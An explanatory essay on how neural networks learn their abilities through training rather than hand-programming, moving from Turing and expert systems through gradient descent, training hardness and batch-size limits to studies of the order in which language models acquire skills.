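# How neural-network AI systems learn, and why their abilities are acquired rather than built in

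## What does it mean for a machine to learn, and why did hand-programming fall short?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which people write a procedure for getting better at a task, and that procedure uses data or practice to produce the program that does the task. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are made with one form of it, deep learning, which trains neural networks. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units with adjustable numbers on the connections between them. In a new network these numbers are random, and the network can do almost nothing. Training changes them gradually until the network can translate, write software or prove theorems.

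A neural network acquires its abilities through training instead of having programmers write them in, and training takes data, computation and time. How much it takes affects how quickly AI can improve. People disagree about whether AI will improve only as fast as its developers can train it, or whether some system could pull far ahead in a matter of days. The idea of teaching a machine instead of programming it is nearly as old as the electronic computer.

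### Turing's estimate

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to know what it would take to program a computer to hold a typed conversation so well that a questioner could not reliably tell it from a person. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to contain. His own output was about a thousand digits of program a day. The multiplication, which he left to the reader, runs:

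1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they never took a day off and, in Turing's words, "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With weekends and holidays off, they would write only about 750 million digits. The second assumption is even more generous, because programmers often have to discard and rewrite code. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

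Alan Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so people might only have to write a short program. An experimenter would build one such child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to.

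Proudfoot's *Child machines* recounts how Turing tried this himself. He began with a machine whose program was incomplete, and used a "pain" signal to cancel tentative lines of code and a "pleasure" signal to make them permanent. He had to simulate the machine with pencil and paper, and it learned so slowly that he called the attempt disappointing.

### Rules written by hand

Most researchers took the other approach, programming, which dominated AI from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, according to Muggleton in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*. Its showpiece was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from human specialists. MYCIN handled medical diagnosis and prescription, while XCON worked out the full specification of each machine ordered from the computer maker DEC. DEC had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for that job.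 By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders at 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

So hand-written rules could work and be profitable, but they were hard to maintain. Wright (1993) gives DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge in XCON, a system of perhaps 6,000 rules, changed every year. Engineers had to keep finding and rewriting outdated rules without breaking the rest. Getting rules out of experts was also so expensive that the problem became known as "Feigenbaum's bottleneck". The rules also did not transfer to other tasks. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that such systems focused sharply on a single task and often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge. A diagnostic program could go on applying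 its rules to a patient they did not fit.

Douglas Lenat tried to widen the domain to everything. His Cyc project, begun in 1984, set out to write down common sense, such as the facts that nobody eats while asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible but their heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopaedias leave out such facts because readers already know them. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million handcrafted axioms. He had always intended these as a starting point, from which the system would gather further knowledge by reading and by machine learning from the mid-1990s.

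Cyc did not take over the work of expanding its own knowledge. Almost three decades later, Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, still described people checking each axiom by hand before adding it. By then Cyc held tens of millions of assertions and had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years, two-thirds of the 3,000 that Turing's calculation implies. The early work produced about ten thousand axioms per person-year, and the average over the whole project is of the same order. Lenat distrusted such counts because one general rule can replace a million specific ones, but they show no sign that Cyc had begun to speed up its own growth. In the company's experiments, larger teams generally got less done in total.

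Entering knowledge by hand took so long because even a simple sentence can depend on many facts. Take a sentence about a horse that enters a barn while its head is still wet. To settle what "its" refers to, an engineer had to enter that horses have heads and barns do not. The engineer would then add that a horse has only one head, keeps the same one for life and never shares it with another horse, and that all of this holds only by default, because there are exceptions such as the many-headed Cerberus. Drawing conclusions from the axioms was also laborious. Cyc's general-purpose theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team quietly switched it off and relied on about 1,100 specialised reasoning modules instead.

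Cyc did keep one advantage, a complete record of the steps and sources behind every answer, and for that reason Lenat and Marcus argued for combining it with language models. But it could not complete the list of rules it needed. Turing had anticipated this problem with an example about traffic lights. A person may have one rule to stop at red and another to go at green, but a fault may light both at once, and Turing agreed that it appears impossible to provide rules for every such eventuality.

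In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then stalls and general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation overtake this approach. He names two such methods, search and learning. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on search. Sutton advises building in only the methods that can discover knowledge, not the knowledge people have already discovered.

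### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of layers of units, called neurons after a loose resemblance to brain cells, and stores nothing like Cyc's sentences. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple transformation to the sum, and passes it on. A large model has billions of these weights, also known as parameters. In a network for images, the early layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers may learn to detect faces and objects. The network learns these features at every level through training, without programmers coding them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts.

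Training uses a single number, called the loss, to measure how wrong the model's outputs are. An algorithm called gradient descent reduces the loss. For each weight, it computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

The smallest possible case, a model that multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, can be worked out on paper. Suppose the model has one example, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The loss is the square of the error, (2*w* − 6)², and its slope, by calculus, is 8*w* − 24. The weight starts at an arbitrary value of 0.5, and each step subtracts one tenth of the slope from the weight.

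| | Weight | Prediction for input 2 | Loss | Slope | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | −20 | +2 |
| After step 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | −4 | +0.4 |
| After step 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 0.04 | −0.8 | +0.08 |
| After step 3 | 2.98 | 5.96 | 0.0016 | | |

Three steps bring the weight close to 3, where the loss would be zero. Dividing 6 by 2 would have given the answer immediately, but the procedure is useful because it still works when no such division is available.

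Too large a step can increase the loss. If we subtract three tenths of the slope instead of one tenth, the weight jumps from 0.5 to 6.5 and then to −1.9, while the loss climbs from 25 to 49 to about 96. The slope describes how the loss changes only near the current weight, so the steps have to stay small. Training therefore needs many steps, which is one reason it takes time.

If we add a second example, in which the input 1 should give 4, no single weight fits both. Gradient descent on the two losses together ends at a weight of 3.2, which is wrong for each example but gives the lowest total loss. The weights of a real model are compromises of the same kind, over far more examples.

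A language model learns through the same loop. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A model with random weights spreads probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens its loss starts at about 10.8. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69. A technique called backpropagation calculates the slopes for all the weights in one backward sweep through the network, and then all the weights change together.

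Developers call the first and broadest stage of this process pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months for leading models, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that describe how the loss falls as models, data and computation grow. During pretraining, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment. They can resume from a checkpoint after a breakdown, and researchers can use it later to test what the model could do at that stage.

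Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine. They may continue training it on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to a reward for the outcome. The reward can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. For the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the reward was the result of the game.

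Turing pointed out that if a pupil is taught only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. In his example, a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. Next-token prediction provides far more feedback, because every token in the text supplies a correction.

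### The learning algorithm and the trained model

In everyday speech, "the AI" can mean either the learning algorithm, which is the procedure that turns data or experience into weights, or the trained model, which is the network with the weights that training produced. In the worked example, the algorithm is essentially one line that subtracts a tenth of the slope from the weight. That line does not contain the number 3, and if it were given an example in which 2 should yield 10, it would arrive at a weight of 5 instead. The ability to triple a number is only in the weight, and it extends to inputs that were not used in training, such as 5, for which the model returns 14.9.

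The same division holds in large systems, though the proportions are very different. The core code that defines and trains a language model can fit into several hundred lines. Far more code keeps thousands of chips working together. None of this code contains French grammar or chess openings, which end up in the model's billions of weights. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what goes on inside networks, said in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people cannot write a program that classifies images, but they can write a neural network that creates one.

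A computer follows fixed rules, so it seems paradoxical that learning could change them. Turing answered in 1950 that the rules of learning stay the same, while the rules that learning changes are more modest and hold only temporarily. In modern terms, gradient descent is the fixed rule, and it changes the weights. Turing also expected that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

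In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a video game character speaks a line, somebody programmed it in, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He credits Olah, a co-founder of the company, with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Growing a model still leaves developers plenty to do. They choose the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, along with the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis. They also filter the data and decide what to reward. Researchers can inspect some of the result. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million recognisable concepts inside one medium-sized model, though he thinks that even a small model may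 hold a billion or more. Finding those concepts required methods invented for the purpose, whereas an engineer who wondered what XCON contained could open the file and read the rule that a colleague had written.

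## Why can the right weights not simply be written down?

In a few simple cases, people can give a model an ability at once by calculating its best weights. One is linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data. The one-weight model above is a linear regression on two examples, in which the input 2 should give 6 and the input 1 should give 4. Gradient descent approaches the best weight, 3.2, in repeated small steps, but algebra gives it directly. The total loss is (2*w* − 6)² + (*w* − 4)², and its slope is 10*w* − 32. The slope is zero where the loss is lowest, so *w* = 32/10 = 3.2.

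Mathematicians call this a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer directly from the data. This approach also works for models with more weights. If the model can also add a constant after multiplying, solving two equations in two unknowns gives a perfect fit, which is to double the input and add 2.

The formula exists because the slope changes at a constant rate as the weight moves. In the first worked example, the slope was −20 at a weight of 0.5 and rose by 8 for each unit increase in the weight, so a single step of 20/8 = 2.5 would have landed exactly on the right weight, 3.

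This no longer works when a model has layers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another. To turn 2 into 6, the two weights must have a product of 3, so 1 and 3 work, as do 3 and 1. The point halfway between these two perfect settings is 2 and 2, which turns 2 into 8. The loss is no longer a single bowl with one lowest point, and its slope no longer changes at a constant rate. Nobody has a general formula for the best weights of a real network, which has many layers.

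### Compiling a known program

People can also write down weights when they already know the program they want. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates short programs written by people into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and layers that process each position separately.

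One program that Lindner and colleagues compiled computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works out which values each variable in the program can take, picks a ready-made block of weights for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers and writes out the weights. In the resulting network, one layer marks every x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and the next layer averages those marks over the text so far. The network needs only 14 numbers at each position, 12 of which encode the input. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance, again without training the networks on any examples.

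The compiled networks are wasteful because the compiler reserves separate space for every variable. Lindner and colleagues went back to gradient descent to compress one into fewer dimensions.

Linear regression has a simple mathematical form, and Tracr starts from a program that somebody has already written. Broad abilities have neither a simple mathematical form nor an existing program to start from. Nobody can write out the program for translating French or for telling a sound proof from a flawed one, and the four decades spent writing Cyc's axioms by hand suggest that people are still far from doing so. A developer can copy the weights of an existing model, but only after somebody has trained it.

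Much of what a translator knows is also arbitrary. Nobody could work out from first principles that the French for "dog" is *chien*. That information has to come from data, whether a person types it in or a learning algorithm extracts it from text. Even with the data, some procedure still has to find weights that put the information to use, and that search is itself hard.

### How hard is the search?

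In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest examined a network of just three neurons in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Two neurons receive the inputs, each 0 or 1, and the third combines their outputs. Every neuron gives one answer if its weighted sum passes a threshold and the opposite answer if it does not. Blum and Rivest asked whether any choice of weights and thresholds would get every example in a given list right.

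They proved that this question is NP-complete. It belongs to a large family of problems for which people can check a proposed answer quickly but know no method that always finds one quickly. Another member is a version of the travelling salesman's search for a short route. A fast method for any problem in the family would yield a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

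The proof turns a puzzle into training data. In the puzzle, a host must divide guests between two tables, and certain groups may not sit entirely at one table. Blum and Rivest turn each guest into a negative example and each group into a positive one, then add a few more examples to rule out weights that would fit without giving an acceptable seating. Weights that fit all the examples exist only if an acceptable seating exists, and the seating can be read from the weights. So a method that could always train three neurons quickly could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

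This theorem concerns the worst case. If, as is widely believed, no fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem, then every training method will become hopelessly slow on some sets of examples as they grow. But ordinary text and photographs are not designed to encode hard puzzles, and the theorem does not establish how hard it is to learn from them. Developers also need only a low loss, not a perfect fit, though accepting some errors does not always make the worst case easier. Blum and Rivest cite an earlier proof by Stephen Judd that, for some larger networks, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete.

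The theorem also applies to a fixed network, but developers can choose another, and the difficulty can come partly from that choice. Blum and Rivest gave the example of a variant of their network in which the third neuron outputs yes when exactly one of the other two does. Training this variant is also NP-complete, at least when inputs can take three values. Yet a single neuron that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any examples that the variant can, and a standard method trains that neuron quickly.

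Abrahamsen and colleagues later showed, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, that finding weights that keep a network's error below a set limit is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most experts expect that problem to be even harder than the NP-complete problems.

Another group of hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. The blog Computational Complexity reported a proof by an OpenAI model in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and a Claude model found the refutation in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Any argument that uses the hypothesis to show that a training problem must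 be slow therefore rests on a false premise. Blum and Rivest's theorem never relied on the hypothesis and still stands.

The refutation does not provide a faster way to train a network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer.

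Meanwhile, gradient descent routinely finds good weights for networks with billions of times more parameters than Blum and Rivest's, and theorists do not fully understand why. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lists this question among the four that organise the field.

### Why the steps must come one after another

Gradient descent avoids much of the search by using only the slopes at the current weights. When the weights change, the slopes change too, so the algorithm must compute them again. Step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has ended, because it starts from the weights that step 499 produces.

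Solving the one-weight example in a single step required knowing how fast the slope changes. For a model with a billion weights, that information would be a table with an entry for every pair of weights. The table would have 10¹⁸ entries and would be out of date as soon as the weights changed.

Developers can still speed up each step by spreading it over many chips. They divide a batch of examples among the chips, compute the slopes on each share and average the results. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, since a handful of sentences may all happen to be about football. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, which makes it safe to take a larger step. But once the estimate is nearly exact, more examples barely improve it, and even an exact slope is accurate only near the current weights.

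McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They considered training a model to a chosen level of performance, where *S* is the number of steps and *E* the number of examples processed:

(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1

*S*min is the fewest steps that could reach that level with unlimited examples per step, and *E*min is the fewest examples that could reach it with unlimited steps. Suppose a developer wants to come within 10 per cent of the fewest possible steps. Then *S*/*S*min is 1.1 and the first bracket is 0.1. The second bracket must be 10, so *E* is eleven times *E*min, and processing that many examples takes about eleven times the computation.

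The ratio *E*min/*S*min is the critical batch size. At that batch size, training takes twice the minimum of both steps and data.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Data, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Going from the second row to the third cuts the number of steps by less than half and multiplies the data by five and a half. Going on to the fourth saves hardly any steps. If the formula is right, adding chips cannot reduce the number of steps below *S*min.

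McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks, including recognising digits, modelling language and playing the video game Dota 2. Their formula describes the pretraining of more recent language models only roughly. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that it fits their pretraining runs fairly well, except at very small batch sizes. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) points to the reason: the formula implies that a single example is the most data-efficient batch, but in practice very small batches do worse.

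Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a more serious failure of the formula. Many developers now hold the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step, constant for most of a run. Under that schedule, larger batches at first need more data to reach a given loss, as the formula predicts, but later in training they need less. They replace the formula with a curve in three pieces.

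These corrections do not remove the minimum number of steps. Zhou and colleagues' curve still has one, and Schaipp models the loss as a sum of terms, one of which shrinks only as the number of steps grows. A larger batch does not reduce that term, so a low enough loss always requires many steps.

Better methods can lower the minimum number of training steps, but training on more data raises it. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on the size of the model. If that pattern holds, a run with a hundred times as much data can use batches about ten times as large, but it needs about ten times as many steps.

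The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training two language models from saved checkpoints, trying a range of batch sizes from each. The largest batch size that did not harm training was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. When they started with small batches and enlarged them on this pattern, a one-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss in 43 per cent fewer steps.

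Changing the optimiser, the rule that converts slopes into changes of the weights, can save more steps. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. The newer Muon treats a layer's weights as one table and evens out the change across it, so that a few strong directions do not dominate. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues compared the two at the chip maker NVIDIA by training a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of text. With AdamW and batches of 25 million tokens, the run takes about 120,000 steps. With Muon and batches three times as large, it takes little more than 40,000, and the model scored about as well on tests of knowledge and coding. If each step took ten seconds, the run would drop from two weeks to about five days, though tens of thousands of steps would still have to follow one another.

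### What has to be built in

Learning also has to start from some assumption about which possibilities are more likely. Suppose three switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen whether the lamp is on or off for six of the eight possible settings. The lamp could be on for both remaining settings, only the first, only the second, or neither. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both settings in one of these four cases, about one setting in two cases, and about neither in the last. If all four cases are equally likely, every learner averages one correct prediction out of two, the same as tossing a coin.

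The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, generalises this. All learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside their training data when that error is averaged equally over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs. An algorithm that does better than chance on some rules must do worse on others.

A broadly capable learner is still possible under the theorem. Nearly all the rules in that average are patternless, like a lamp wired at random, whereas the real world is full of regularities. A learner can succeed on a very wide range of real problems if it favours the kinds of pattern the world tends to contain. But it has to favour some patterns over others, and it cannot get that preference from data alone. Researchers call such built-in preferences the learner's inductive bias.

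The one-weight model's only example was that 2 should give 6, which fits both tripling and adding 4. For an input of 5, tripling gives 15 and adding 4 gives 9. The model learned to triple because a person had chosen a form for it that allowed only multiplication.

In a large network, the architecture plays the same role. Many image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so what they learn about an edge in one corner also applies everywhere else. People also choose the objective and the data before training begins, and a model trained on text that contains no chess will learn little about the game.

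The optimiser also influences which solution is reached, in ways that are harder to see. For instance, a model might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight, add the results, and be trained on one example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but gradient descent starting from zero always ends at 1 and 1, because the error has the same slope for both weights at every step. Weights of 2 and 0 fit the data equally well, but give different outputs when one input is missing. Which solutions gradient descent tends to reach in large networks is part of the open question that Zhao describes.

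Abilities can be partly built in and partly acquired, as in animals, which inherit some structure and learn the rest. In a network compiled with Tracr, people specify everything. In linear regression, they choose the form of the line and fit its numbers to data. In a language model, they supply the code, an objective and a selection of text, and training sets the weights. Building in more reduces the data a model needs, but it also narrows what the model can learn. Two data points are enough to set both weights of a straight line, but no amount of data will make it fit a curve.

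## In what order does a network acquire its abilities?

A network learns some patterns in its training data long before others. One cause is visible in the earlier model, which multiplies its input by two weights in turn and is simple enough to solve with algebra.

### Strong patterns come first

If the two weights are *a* and *b*, the model has learned its task when their product, *u*, reaches a target *s*. With a loss of half the squared error, ½(*s* − *ab*)², the slope is −*b*(*s* − *ab*) with respect to *a* and −*a*(*s* − *ab*) with respect to *b*. How fast each weight changes therefore depends on the size of the other. When both start near zero, they change slowly at first. As each weight grows, it speeds up the other. The product therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off as the error approaches zero.

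In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) used this curve to describe much larger models called deep linear networks. These have several layers of neurons that only multiply and add, without the simple transformation that ordinary neurons apply to the sum. A deep linear network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, so it has little practical use, but the extra layers change how it learns.

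Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns. Each has a strength *s*, which measures how much of the data the pattern accounts for. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small, each pattern follows its own S-shaped curve, almost as if the others were absent:

rate of change of *u* = 2*ηu*(*s* − *u*)

Here *η* is the learning rate. If *u* starts at a small value *u*₀, the number of steps needed to learn half the pattern is:

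*t* = ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1) / (2*ηs*)

The strength appears in the denominator and again inside a logarithm, which changes slowly. Learning time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

Suppose the data contain one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1. The learning rate is 0.01, and *u* starts at 0.01 for both.

| Steps | Share of strong pattern learned (*s* = 4) | Share of weak pattern learned (*s* = 1) |
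|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1% |
| 50 | 12% | 3% |
| 75 | 50% | 4% |
| 100 | 88% | 7% |
| 150 | almost 100% | 17% |
| 230 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 97% |

The network takes about three times as long to learn half of the weak pattern as it does to learn half of the strong one. The ratio would approach four if the weights started closer to zero, because the logarithm would then matter less. At step 100 the network has learned most of the strong pattern and very little of the weak one, although both were in the data from the beginning. A single-layer network with the same learning rate would have learned half of each pattern at about step 69.

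A pattern tends to be strong when it involves many items and many of their properties. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Only the animals can move, and each item also has a property of its own, such as flying for the canary and swimming for the salmon. The division between animals and plants covers all four items, so it is stronger than the division between canary and salmon. The network therefore learns to separate animals from plants before it learns to separate birds from fish.

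In between, the network makes a new mistake. When it can distinguish animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon, its best estimate of the chance that either can fly is the average for animals, one half. Its score for "a salmon can fly" rises from near zero towards one half, then falls back once the network learns to distinguish the two. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones, a belief they cannot have learned from experience. The researchers also proved that single-layer networks never go through such a phase.

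A network may never learn a pattern that is too weak. Saxe and colleagues calculated how large a category hidden in random noise must be for a deep linear network to learn it. In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, for example, members of a category might have each of its typical features 40 per cent of the time, while other items have them 10 per cent of the time. By their formula, the network can learn the category if it has 40 members and 40 typical features, but not if it has 35 of each.

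These results are exact only for networks that are not used in practice. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues also simulated a network with ordinary, nonlinear neurons on data about a family tree of items. The network's learning followed similar curves, but they warned that the resemblance probably depends on the problem.

### Simple solutions before complicated ones

Ordinary networks also tend to find simple solutions before complicated ones, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple solution as one that a network could express with few working parts. Depending on the architecture, these parts are neurons, attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), or the small filters that scan an image.

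A large network can behave like a small one for long stretches of training. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they also have identical slopes, so every step changes them equally and they continue to act as one neuron. The network then approaches the best solution a smaller network could reach. There the slopes are almost zero and the loss barely falls, until some small difference grows and another neuron begins to compute something different. For example, a network fitting a curve with straight segments may first find the best line with one bend and then the best line with two.

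Zhang and colleagues proved that such resting places exist in a wide range of architectures. Their explanation of how training moves from one to the next relies partly on heuristic arguments about two-layer networks. The stages also depend on the starting weights, and the same architecture can improve smoothly if it starts from different ones.

Simplicity bias can stop a network from learning a complicated pattern at all. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the right answer perfectly. In one, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to classify it. The networks used only the simplest feature. Their accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers scrambled the complex features, but fell to chance when they scrambled the simple one. Once a network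 can classify every image from the digit, hardly any error remains to train it to use the photograph.

### From word counts to longer passages

The simplest useful pattern in language is how often each word occurs. Slightly more complicated patterns are how often a word follows a given word, a given pair of words, and so on. Researchers call a run of *n* words an n-gram, and a person could build a crude text predictor just by counting n-grams.

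Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared language models' predictions at 1,418 checkpoints with the frequencies of single words and of runs of two to five words. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used the transformer, Mamba or RWKV architecture. In all of them, the predictions came closest to single-word frequencies early in training, then to two-word frequencies, and so on up to five words. As the match with longer runs improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in larger models.

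One would expect this order from the linear network. A word's frequency is relevant to every prediction, while knowing how a particular five-word phrase continues helps only when that phrase appears.

Michaelov and colleagues also found that word frequency, n-gram counts, and similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words. The figure covers words from ordinary sentences, most of which need no calculation or argument, so the rest of the variation could still contain much of what makes a model useful.

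A smaller experiment shows why copying might come before other skills. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on lists of equations, many of them in clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 can equal 2. Letters stood for the numbers, and each letter's meaning changed from list to list. Copying the answer from an identical equation earlier in the list would solve about 68 per cent of the problems, averaged over lists of different lengths. Finding the same equation with its two inputs swapped would solve another 12 per cent. The model's accuracy on problems it could not solve by copying stayed low early in training and rose later.

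Models also seem to learn grammatical word forms before their representations of word meanings settle. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether checkpoints gave a higher probability to "I love books." than to "I love book." In the Pythia family of models, this skill began to develop within the first 100 million tokens of training and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. The numbers that represent word meanings inside the models began to settle well after 1 billion tokens and stabilised after 100 billion.

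The two measurements are not quite comparable. The grammar test scores a model's predictions, while the meaning test measures how closely its internal numbers match those at the end of the run. A longer run could therefore make meanings appear to settle later. In the OLMo 3 model, meanings stabilised at about 2 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as in Pythia. Both points were around a third of the way through training, so the length of the run may explain much of the delay.

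*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn to predict tokens of general language earlier than tokens from reasoning texts, and that code takes the longest on average. This order holds even when all the material is mixed together throughout training.

### The implicit curriculum

Different models may acquire the same skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. It also predicts that models acquire skills before the tasks that combine them, even though nobody has arranged the training data as a course of lessons.

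Liu and colleagues wrote 91 short tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and working out who "she" refers to. The 38 composite tasks combine operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 20 checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training, though the Pythia runs ended at 300 billion.

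They recorded the first checkpoint at which each model's accuracy on a task passed a fixed threshold, such as 80 per cent. They then compared the resulting orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models acquire the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged .81 over all pairs of models and ranged from .64 to .93.

Copying came first, followed by simple operations on letters, finding facts in a passage and working out what pronouns refer to. Logic and basic world knowledge came next. Multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late.

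Liu and colleagues report 45 pairs of models, which requires ten models, but they list only nine, which make 36 pairs. Their appendix counts 36 pairs, while their table of correlations includes a tenth model, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The discrepancy makes little difference, because without the tenth model the correlations in the table average .82 and have the same range.

The evidence that composite tasks come after their components is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either component. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three cases before both. Some delay would also occur if the model made more mistakes on longer tasks. A model that gets each of two operations right 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets both right 72 per cent of the time, so it would pass the 80 per cent threshold on the components but not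 on the composite.

The shared order also depends on how emergence is defined. Liu and colleagues tried a relative threshold, which counts a skill as emerged when a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score on the task. The mean correlation fell to .53 with a threshold of 50 per cent and to .50 with one of 80 per cent, and some pairs of models scored below .1. They suggest that relative thresholds are misleading because a model whose accuracy peaks at 10 per cent would count as having acquired the skill at 8 per cent.

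Relative thresholds are open to reasonable objection, but fixed ones are biased too. Almost any model reaches 80 per cent sooner on easy tasks, so agreement between models on the order of tasks partly reflects a shared ranking of difficulty. Liu and colleagues also placed all the tasks that a model never mastered together at the end of its order, which raises the agreement between models that fail at the same tasks. Their results are stronger evidence that models become competent at tasks in a common order than that they start to improve in a common order.

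The checkpoints are also tens of billions of tokens apart, so the study cannot show the order of skills that emerge between the same two checkpoints. The Pythia models made most of their progress on word forms within the first 10 billion tokens.

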